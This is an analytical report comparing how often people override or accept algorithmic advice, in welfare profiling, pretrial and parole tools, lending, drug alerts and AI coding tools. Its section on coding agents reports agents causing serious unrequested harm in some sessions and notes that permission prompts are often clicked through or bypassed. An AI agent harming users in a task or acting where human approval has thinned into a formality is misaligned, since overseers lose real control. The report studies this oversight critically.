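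Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, combined interviews with documents and statistics and found that clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought a man belonged in profile II could choose interview answers that led the computer to put him there, and the ministry's records would then show the profile as accepted. Virginia's pretrial officers did much the same when they revisited borderline assessments. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) adds that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person's wishes, while others treated the computer's result as final.

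A survey of staff at 190 job centres in 2019 asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report the answers:

| When the profile seemed wrong, the clerk corrected it | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with a correction rate below 4 percent. If clerks corrected at least half of the profiles they doubted, they doubted fewer than 8 percent of all profiles, which is surprisingly few for a tool that so many centres considered useless. Perhaps they disliked profiling in general but seldom disagreed with the result for a particular person. They may also have overstated how often they corrected the result, or counted cases where they changed the answers entered into the tool instead.

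Clerks' corrections in Poland can't show whether they were better than the tool at predicting who would find work, because the tool was never designed to predict that. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry first decided what share of people each profile should hold, then adjusted the scoring to produce those shares. A clerk who moved someone from profile III to profile II was therefore disagreeing with a decision about how to ration help.

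The scheme ended in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have defined which personal data it used. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes from the scheme that people's ability to oversee an automated system depends partly on policy, the organisation, their professional standing and the technology itself. Earlier research had mostly blamed people's mental limitations for their reliance on such systems. Training clerks to be more sceptical would have done little for those who already doubted the result but had no time to explain why.

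### Why the rates are so far apart

The table compares the systems, with cells left empty where the sources give no figure. The two rows for the southeastern county repeat Bechtel and colleagues' results on the Public Safety Assessment. In those results, pretrial officers, not the tool, made the recommendations to detain.

| System | Years | Who decides | Cases counted | Override rate | Direction | Source |
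|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial advice to detain, southeastern US county | | Judge | 6,619 | 55% | More lenient | Bechtel and colleagues |
| Pretrial advice to release, same county | | Judge | 1,867 | 19% | Harsher | Bechtel and colleagues |
| New York City release assessment | | Judge | | | Harsher | Data Collaborative for Justice |
| Virginia diversion score | From 2002 | Judge | Defendants advised for diversion | About 60% (median judge) | Harsher | Stevenson and Doleac |
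| Pennsylvania sentencing tool | From 2020 | Judge | | | | Pruss |
| Georgia parole supervision | 2013–2015 | Parole officer | 8,352 near a cut-off | 26% | 11% stricter, 15% more lenient | Assamidanov and Powell |
| Douglas County child protection | | Team of caseworkers | | | | Eiermann and colleagues |
| Polish profiling, first six months | 2014 | Clerk | All profiles | 0.6% | | Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues |
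| Polish profiling, later figure | | Clerk | All profiles | Below 4% | | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |

The choice of cases explains some, but not all, of the gap between Georgia and Poland. Georgia's 26 percent covers only people near a cut-off, where a small doubt about the score is enough to justify another level. Even if officers had never overridden the advice for anyone else in the full data set of over 25,000 people, the overall rate would be just under 9 percent, more than double Poland's rate of at most 4 percent.

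The number of options a tool offers also affects how often people override it. Georgia's officers overrode 34 percent of recommendations for high supervision, the middle level, compared with 17 and 18 percent for the levels at either end. The middle rate is higher mainly because officers could override in either direction, and the total counts both kinds of override. They were not obviously more sceptical of the middle recommendation, and stricter overrides were rarer there than at the standard level. A tool with only two possible recommendations has no middle level, so its override rate could be lower for that reason alone.

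Other differences reflect what people had to do to accept or reject the advice. A Polish clerk could accept a profile and move on to the next person, while changing it meant writing a justification and perhaps answering to a supervisor. In Pennsylvania, ignoring the box took no work, while following it could delay a sentence by two months. Virginia's judges risked blame if someone they diverted committed a serious crime. In each place, people tended to make the decision that carried the least effort or risk for them, whether or not the tool recommended it. This pattern across three very different systems is not proof, but it predicts both the low Polish override rate and the high Virginian one better than general trust or distrust of algorithms would.

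Professional standing probably adds to the effect. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot," and few job centre clerks could say anything similar to their managers. But standing can't be the whole explanation, because Douglas County's caseworkers have far less of it than judges and also rarely deferred to a score. They discussed each report as a team, so unlike a clerk alone with a queue of people, they had a chance to defend a different view.

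### Deference in the records

These override rates also don't show whether people deferred to the algorithm or agreed with it, because nobody recorded which supervision level Georgia's officers would have chosen without the score, or which profile Polish clerks would have picked on their own.

A third of the staff in the Polish survey said that they mostly or always left a profile alone even when it seemed wrong to them, so some staff deferred to the computer without agreeing with it. The survey doesn't show how many unemployed people this affected, or whether the clerks' own choices would have served them better.

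## Override counts in lending and medicine

Lenders and hospitals can check overrides in ways that Polish job centres could not. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower it approved against an algorithm's recommendation has repaid, and a hospital can ask doctors and pharmacists to review patients' charts and judge each dismissed warning.

### Loans on the wrong side of the cut-off

Unlike a pretrial score, a high credit score means low risk. The lender sets a cut-off, and its system recommends approving applicants who reach it. In a low-side override, the lender approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, it refuses someone who scored above it. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a guide from a compliance firm, also applies these terms to loan conditions, such as an interest rate better or worse than the algorithm's.

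American bank supervisors have long told lenders to track how overrides turn out. In a bulletin on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, told managers to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides", and to reconsider the cut-off or the model if the model's performance worsened. Supervisors also prefer overrides to be rare. Asurity quotes a Federal Reserve manual that lists "few exceptions to established policies and procedures" as a mark of strong risk management. The trade site BankersOnline reports a rumour that examiners look for discrimination when overrides exceed 10 percent, but adds that the written examination procedures contain no such limit.

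Suppose a lender's cut-off score is 620. Last year it made 1,000 loans to applicants who scored between 620 and 639, and 70 defaulted. Another 1,000 applicants scored between 600 and 619. Loan officers approved 200 of them, and 14 defaulted. The default rate is 7 percent in both groups, so the low-side overrides did as well as the loans just above the cut-off. Comparing the overrides with all approved loans would be unfair, because borrowers with very high scores hardly ever default, and the overrides would look poor beside them even if every one was worth approving.

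This comparison doesn't show whether the officers have any special insight. If the model predicted that 10 percent of applicants scoring 600 to 619 would default, about 20 of 200 picked at random would default, compared with 14 of the officers' picks. Random picks would produce 14 or fewer defaults about one time in ten, so the lender would need more overrides to be confident. Officers may also have lent these borrowers less or asked for a guarantor, which could reduce defaults even if the officers couldn't tell who was a good risk.

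High-side overrides are hard to evaluate because refused applicants have no loan on which to default, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. If officers refused 50 applicants who scored above 620, the lender's records would be the same whether 2 or 10 of them would have defaulted. Some of the 50 may borrow elsewhere, but how they repay a different loan on different terms is only a rough guide to how they would have repaid the one they were refused.

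### A slider for trade credit

This problem is smaller when the decision is how much to lend rather than whether to lend, because most borrowers still receive some credit and their payments can be observed. In *Machine + Man* (2019; journal version *Machine plus man*, 2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment on such decisions with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, a limit on how much the customer should owe.

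Many suppliers restricted how far their credit staff could depart from the recommended credit line, and most used the Credit2B report to document loan approvals. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that started at the recommended line. Staff could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about a customer, and the report changed to match. Both groups still saw the model's recommendation, but the slider made it easier to override.

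Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues compared what customers owed with the recommended credit lines. The gap averaged 62 percent across the sample, and it grew by 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Total lending did not change. Staff made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

Defaults among the slider group's customers then fell by 13 percent more than in the other group, where a default means credit that went from current to as much as 30 days late. Their debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency. The gain came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The extra freedom made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with such accounts. Costello and colleagues infer that staff have information about obscure customers that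 is missing from the model, while the model already includes most of what matters about the visible ones.

The slider group did worse on payment when many suppliers were competing for the customer. Staff may have accepted that risk to win business. Orders grew 68 percent more in the slider group, though the data do not show which customers placed them. A lender that judged these overrides only by defaults could conclude that staff had misjudged the risk when they had knowingly accepted it to make a sale.

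The experiment measured only two months of results, which is too short for many serious defaults to appear. The researchers did not preregister their subgroups, though earlier theory guided the choice. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Random assignment still makes this much better evidence than a count of overrides.

### Approving what the model refused

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that lends to small businesses in Zhejiang, China. The company switched from human decisions to fully automated ones in 2021. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer make up for risk by charging more, and its model rejected so many applicants that growth suffered. The company therefore brought people back into its decisions. Since mid-2023, loan officers have read the model's report, spent about half an hour online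 with the applicant and made the final decision.

The model had advised refusing 60.9 percent of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The sample leaves out applications that officers refused, so this figure is not an override rate. Suppose the model advises refusing 90 of 100 applicants, and officers approve the other 10 plus 15 of the 90. Overrides then make up 60 percent of approved loans, although the officers followed the model in 85 percent of cases.

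Officers also changed the loan terms. On average, they lent 161,846 yuan where the model recommended 126,947, charged 14.51 percent interest where it recommended 18.15, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay. Chen and colleagues estimate what each loan would have earned on the model's terms. The officers' terms earned more on 52 percent of loans but less on average, by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, because their shortfalls were larger than their gains. Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, the worst shortfall was 27 percent of the amount lent and the best gain was 11 percent.

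These estimates can't show whether officers were right to approve loans that the model recommended refusing. The model produces an amount and an interest rate even when it recommends refusal, and Chen and colleagues use those terms as the alternative. For 60.9 percent of the sample, they are therefore comparing two versions of a loan, although following the model would have meant no loan. They also assume that borrowers would have drawn and repaid the same proportion of a more expensive loan, which probably makes the model look better than it is. In a simpler comparison, closer to the one for low-side overrides above, loans that the model had recommended refusing earned less than loans that it had recommended approving. The lower-earning loans may still have made money, though, and the lender wanted to grow.

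The officers helped most when their comments recorded the kinds of facts the model did not use, such as a son's offer to help with interest payments. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, and in the half hour before dinner. From July 2024, the company explicitly counted defaults in officers' evaluations. Personal ties then did less damage, but complicated applications and fatigue did more, perhaps because the new policy gave officers more to think about.

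ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers in a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University decided more accurately when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

People do not always do better than algorithms on difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. This looks like the reverse of the result for obscure trade customers because the two kinds of case are hard to judge for different reasons. A complex application contains many recorded facts to weigh, which suits an algorithm. An obscure customer's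 file is missing important facts, which a supplier who talks to the company every week may know.

### How often clinicians dismiss drug alerts

Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and can warn of an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. The clinician can change the order or override the alert. A 2006 review of 17 papers found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

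The range has hardly changed since. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46.2 to 96.2 percent. Two newer reviews cover only alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pools 16 articles and reports a rate of 90 percent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found a pooled rate of 79.8 percent. Neither average is a good guide to the rate at any particular hospital. Individual studies in the 2025 review range from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, and chance explains almost none of the variation between studies in the 2024 review.

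### Experts judge the overrides

Karen Nanji and colleagues had reviewers judge whether clinicians were right to dismiss alerts. Their outpatient study covered 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Clinicians overrode 82,889 alerts, or 53 percent, and the reviewers considered about half of these overrides appropriate. In a later study of a 793-bed hospital, Nanji's group found that clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60 percent of overrides were appropriate. (Poly and colleagues list 46.2 percent for the hospital study, which is also the bottom of their range, but this does not match the study's own figure.)

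In studies like these, a panel of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for each type of alert and checks the overrides against patients' charts. For example, a doctor might dismiss an allergy alert with the reason "patient took previously without allergic reaction". The panel would accept this reason if the chart showed earlier doses and no reaction.

The ratings differed greatly by type of alert. The outpatient figures come from Poly and colleagues:

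| Type of alert | Outpatient alerts overridden | Outpatient overrides judged appropriate | Hospital overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 98% |
| Substitute from the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 62% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |

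Outpatient clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers approved of 92 percent of the allergy overrides and only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. A manager who saw only the override rates would miss this difference.

The drug-interaction ratings vary much more, from 12 percent in Nanji's outpatient study to 62 percent in the hospital study, and from 0 to 95 percent across Poly and colleagues' review. The patients and alerts differed between these studies, and so did the panels' criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still have been wrong.

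Harm to patients would be a better test, but only 5 of the 23 studies looked for it. In one study of intensive care, reviewers judged about four in five overrides appropriate, and the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be linked to an actual or potential injury from a drug. That suggests the ratings reflect real differences in risk to patients, though reviewers who think an override was a mistake may be more likely to see potential harm in it.

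### When a rate above 90 percent is sound

An alert's positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of its warnings that point to a real problem. When real problems are rare, even software that catches most of them can have a very low PPV.

Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The software flags 90 of the dangerous orders and 10 percent of the 9,900 safe ones, which produces 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, so the PPV is 8.3 percent. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would heed those 90 and override the other 990, for an override rate of 91.7 percent. In general, the ideal override rate for such alerts is 1 − PPV.

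Now suppose that better software still catches 90 dangerous orders but raises false alarms on only 1 percent of the safe ones. It produces 189 alerts, with a PPV of 48 percent and an ideal override rate of 52 percent. If doctors kept overriding 92 percent of alerts, they would dismiss 174. Only 99 alerts are false alarms, so doctors would dismiss at least 75 of the 90 real warnings.

A low PPV also makes careless doctors look good in expert reviews. With the original software, a doctor who dismissed all 1,080 alerts without reading them would be right 990 times, so a panel would rate 91.7 percent of the overrides appropriate. Outpatient allergy overrides in Nanji's study received almost exactly that rating, which doesn't show whether the clinicians read each alert carefully or clicked through alerts that were mostly wrong. Panels could find out by also rating accepted alerts. If clinicians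 are reading carefully, real problems should be much more common among the alerts they accept than among those they dismiss.

Comparing override rates across patients can give some idea of how carefully clinicians read alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had already had such a drug, but only 4 percent when the patient had not. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients with the most impaired metabolism (30 percent) than for those with a milder impairment (39 percent). This pattern would not appear if clinicians dismissed every alert unread, though some of it could come from routinely renewing old prescriptions.

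Even when the override rate is low, most overrides can be inappropriate. Another outpatient system raised alerts on 2.7 percent of prescriptions, and doctors overrode 38.7 percent of those alerts. Reviewers considered only 2.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. When most alerts are relevant, doctors can safely dismiss few of them.

Hospitals cannot simply switch off the alerts that doctors override most. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that doctors differ in their knowledge of drugs and departments differ in how routinely they monitor patients. A warning to check a patient's blood is redundant on a ward that tests every morning but may be valuable on one that doesn't. Some hospitals instead grade alerts by severity and may block the most dangerous orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in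 Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which 54 percent of mid-level warnings stopped the prescription, compared with 1 percent of low-level reminders.

Fewer overrides might not make patients much safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients, most of them from randomised trials. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they targeted were 14 percent lower with alerts, but the margin of error ranges from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher, so the alerts may not have prevented any of these interactions.

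### What a sensible rate depends on

An override rate of 10 percent may worry a bank examiner, while 90 percent can be reasonable in a hospital, largely because the recommendations differ in quality. Staff could add little to Credit2B's model when a customer was listed or active on social media, so frequent overrides in those cases would mostly have been wasted effort. Doctors should override most alerts if eleven out of twelve are false alarms, as in the first PPV example.

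Frequent errors by the system justify frequent overrides only if people can tell which recommendations are wrong. In the lending example, the model predicted that 90 percent of applicants scoring 600 to 619 would repay, so most of those refused would have repaid. But if one default costs as much as 12 repaid loans earn, approving all 1,000 applicants would lose money, because the 900 repaid loans would earn 900 units and the 100 defaults would lose 1,200. The 200 loans that officers picked would earn 186 units and lose 168, for a small profit of 18.

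A doctor can often find out within a minute that an alert is wrong, because the chart shows that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. A loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay, so even if many refused applicants would have repaid, the officer can sensibly override a refusal only when they know something about the applicant that the score leaves out.

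## Acceptance of generative AI suggestions at work

Studies of generative AI tools often report an acceptance rate, the share of suggestions or proposed actions that users accept. This is because these tools write text or code instead of scoring a case, and users don't have to respond to the output. A programmer who dislikes a suggested line of code can just keep typing, whereas a loan officer who disagrees with a credit model still has to approve or refuse the applicant, and the lender's records show the decision.

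An acceptance rate of 27 percent does not mean an override rate of 73 percent, because a programmer can ignore a suggestion without disagreeing with it. She may already have been typing the same thing, or she may never have read the suggestion. She can also accept a suggestion and later rewrite part of it or delete it.

### From shown to kept

In an early example, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, rejected some suggestions and later edited or deleted some of those they had accepted. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) analysed four weeks of records from 2,047 people using a free preview version in early 2022. The researchers, who worked for GitHub, checked each accepted suggestion up to ten minutes later and counted it as mostly unchanged if edits affected less than a third of it.

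| Stage | Average per user | Share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 13% |

Code that is mostly intact after ten minutes may still be removed or rewritten later. A programmer who saw 1,000 suggestions and treated them as the average Copilot user did would accept 270, and about 205 would still be mostly intact ten minutes later. If, over the following week, she removed 40 of these because her team dropped a feature and rewrote 30 after a colleague commented on them, 135 would remain. Her acceptance rate would be 27 percent, but only half of the suggestions she accepted, or 13.5 percent of those she saw, would have lasted a week.

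The 135 surviving suggestions aren't necessarily the good ones, since some may contain bugs that nobody has found yet, and some of the deleted ones may have shown her how to solve a problem. Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users how productive they felt with the tool, and were surprised that the acceptance rate predicted the answers better than any measure of how long suggestions lasted. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with the answers. To explain this, the researchers suggest that a rough template users can edit may help as much as a perfect but obvious line.

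Even the acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity only weakly. The correlation was 0.24, so the acceptance rate accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in perceived productivity between users.

### How the software changes the rate

Copilot showed a suggestion at only about one in seven opportunities. If GitHub had limited it to the suggestions users were most likely to accept, the acceptance rate would probably have risen even with the same users and the same code-writing model. Such filtering is less likely to distort a court's override rate, because the court has to decide every case.

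Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting suggestions in half can also raise the acceptance rate. Suppose a programmer accepts 27 of 100 suggestions, a rate of 27 percent. Now the tool shows only the first half of each suggestion, and offers the second half if she accepts the first. To get the same code as before, she accepts 27 first halves and 27 second halves. That is 54 of 127 suggestions, or 43 percent.

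Comparisons between tools are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of 10 percent for an earlier tool, IntelliCode Compose, and think the difference from their own result might come from the kind of code each tool suggested or from how the tools displayed their suggestions.

American users accepted 21.2 percent of Copilot's suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5 percent at weekends. The difference seems to come from the mix of users. People who mostly coded on weekdays accepted a smaller share of suggestions whenever they worked, and everyone accepted a smaller share outside their usual hours.

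### A trial that timed the work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how long programming tasks took with and without AI. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that can answer questions and edit files on request, with Claude models.

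Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The developers accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated, according to data from 13 of the 16. This is higher than the Copilot figure, but the two figures measure different things. Copilot's suggestions appeared unasked and took almost no effort to ignore, while Cursor's output often came in response to a request that the developer had spent time writing. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

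Developers also had to check and revise the code they accepted. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers working with AI spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

Developers can lose time overall even when they accept 44 percent of the answers. Suppose that writing a request, waiting and reading the answer takes three minutes, and that each accepted answer saves six minutes after subtracting editing time. Then 100 requests take 300 minutes and save 264, and the developer would need to accept at least half of the answers to break even. These timings are invented, and the real ones surely varied from task to task. Becker and colleagues list unreliable output as one of five likely causes of the slowdown,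 along with the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them, but the trial was too small to separate the causes.

The developers could have stopped using AI at any time, and presumably would have if they had noticed it was slowing them down. So even if experts often choose to accept a tool's suggestions, that is poor evidence that the tool saves them time. The result also weakens the case for judging Copilot's acceptance rate by how productive its users felt.

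The slowdown is probably out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new recruits. Neither estimate rules out zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it, so the experiment lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

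### Permission prompts

Later tools include coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by themselves by searching files, editing them and running commands. The user of an agent accepts or rejects actions instead of suggested text, and a bad action can delete data or publish a secret before anyone can correct it.

Anthropic's agent Claude Code can stop and ask permission before it acts. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure to support a change to the product, and outsiders have not checked it. The company argues that a rate this high suggests many people click through without reading.

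That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors dismiss drug alerts without reading them. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous commands will approve 99.5 percent. A user who rejects 3 percent might be catching every dangerous command along with some harmless ones that seem pointless, or might be rejecting at random. Anthropic also planted dangerous commands among the safe ones, which is a more direct test.

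When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people look more closely at plans. But users may also reject a plan to ask for changes, and they have more reason to be particular about an hour of work than about one command. The two rates could differ this much even if users read everything with equal care.

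The 97 percent approval rate also leaves out actions that users were never asked to approve. About half of command-line Claude Code users have written rules that automatically allow some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed. If an agent attempts 1,000 actions and 800 need no permission, the approval rate covers only the other 200. If the user approves 97 percent of those, 994 actions go ahead in total and the user stops six.

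Automatic approval is more common among experienced users. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it earlier, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among experienced users even if nobody's habits changed.

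Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, where another AI system checks each action in place of the user. Users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the gap doesn't show that automated checks led to less harm. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. As more users switch, approval rates will cover a smaller share of agents' actions.

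### Merging finished changes

An agent can also finish an entire change before asking anyone to accept it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. The share of pull requests merged is a kind of acceptance rate, but it leaves out everything the programmer discarded before opening the pull request.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for coding tools without a spending limit. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

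The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent while volume more than doubled, so the number left unmerged rose from about two per developer each month to almost seven. Some of these may have been waiting for review.

Review changed far more than the merge rate did. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applying these shares to the monthly averages gives a rough picture of what happened to each developer's work:

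| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 8 | 9 |
| A person approved it without comment | 11 | 21 |
| No person reviewed it | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 21 | 44 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on barely rose, so almost all of the extra ones were approved without comment or received no human review. The company relied on AI reviewers instead, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human review became thinner for code in general, and people were no less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes by the same author in the same month.

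He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports that limited conclusion.

The falling share of pull requests that reverse earlier changes doesn't rule out a slower decline in code quality. Reversals per developer still grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and their share fell only because other pull requests grew faster. Someone must also notice a fault before undoing it, which is less likely if fewer people read the code. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old problems or new ones introduced by AI.

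AI may not have caused all of the extra output. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Its main estimate was a 46 percent increase. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adoption as increases of 14 and 18 percent, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some of the gain may reflect their enthusiasm rather than the effect of AI.

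They do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent increase could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, whose developers worked on large, familiar projects that were about ten years old on average.

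### Drafts and suggested replies

For an AI-written report or email, the closest measure to an acceptance rate is the share of the draft that remains in the version a person sends. In customer support, where software suggests replies during customer chats, it is the share of suggestions that the employee uses. As with code completion, neither measure captures cases where an employee learns from a suggestion but writes something different.

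Generative AI at work has mainly benefited less experienced people. He et al. cite Noy and Zhang's experiment on writing (2023) and research on customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) as evidence. If beginners gain the most, they should usually accept more suggestions than experts do.

In a hypothetical support team, half the employees are beginners and half are experts. The suggested reply is better than a beginner's own in 80 of 100 chats and better than an expert's in 20. If employees accept only the suggestions that are better than their own replies, beginners accept 80 percent, experts accept 20 percent, and the team accepts 50 percent. The team's rate would also be 50 percent if every employee accepted half of the suggestions, but each beginner would then reject at least 30 better replies per 100 chats, and each expert would send at least 30 that were no better than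 their own.

Comparing employees' acceptance of suggestions with their output doesn't fully establish whether accepting them helps. Someone who uses more of the suggested replies may finish more chats because the replies are good, or because she gets the easy questions, which the software also answers well. Similarly, He and colleagues caution that their heaviest AI users may have used the tools more because they were already productive.

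### What a high acceptance rate can mean

A high acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions are good, but people may also accept doubtful ones because they are easy to undo. If a correct suggestion saves a programmer *s* seconds and a wrong one takes *u* seconds to remove, accepting it saves time on average when the chance that it is correct is above *u*/(*s* + *u*). If *s* is 50 and *u* is 10, that threshold is about 17 percent, so she can sensibly accept code that she thinks is probably wrong.

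The bail judge's calculation applies here too, and users should be much more certain before approving a suggestion when a mistake would do serious harm. If approving a command saves one minute but a mistake would take eight hours to repair, the user should be at least 99.8 percent sure before approving it. An approval rate that is sensible for edits to a draft could therefore be reckless for commands that delete files.

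The programmer must also notice when a suggestion is wrong. Automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one, can catch some of these errors, so a team with thorough tests can safely accept more code with less reading. But tests don't cover everything that matters to a project. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running on an early-2025 model could often get the core of a change right but left out documentation, broke style rules or failed to write required tests.

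Weak review can also raise acceptance, because people who don't look for faults have no reason to reject anything. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals and unreviewed merges could have kept the merge rate high even if the code had become worse. The rate was 91 percent in early 2025 and 85 percent in April 2026, when the review process was much less demanding.

Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what happened after people accepted something. The main studies differ in how far they followed it:

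| Source | What people accepted | Rate | What the researchers checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Code suggestions | 27% | Edits within ten minutes |
| Becker and colleagues | Generated code | Under 44% | Time to finish the task, including changes after review |
| Anthropic | Agent's actions | 97% | Harm in flagged sessions |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | 85% | Reversals and bug fixes |

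Becker and colleagues ran the strongest test, because they assigned AI at random and counted the time spent on corrections. Their trial could still have missed problems that appeared months later.

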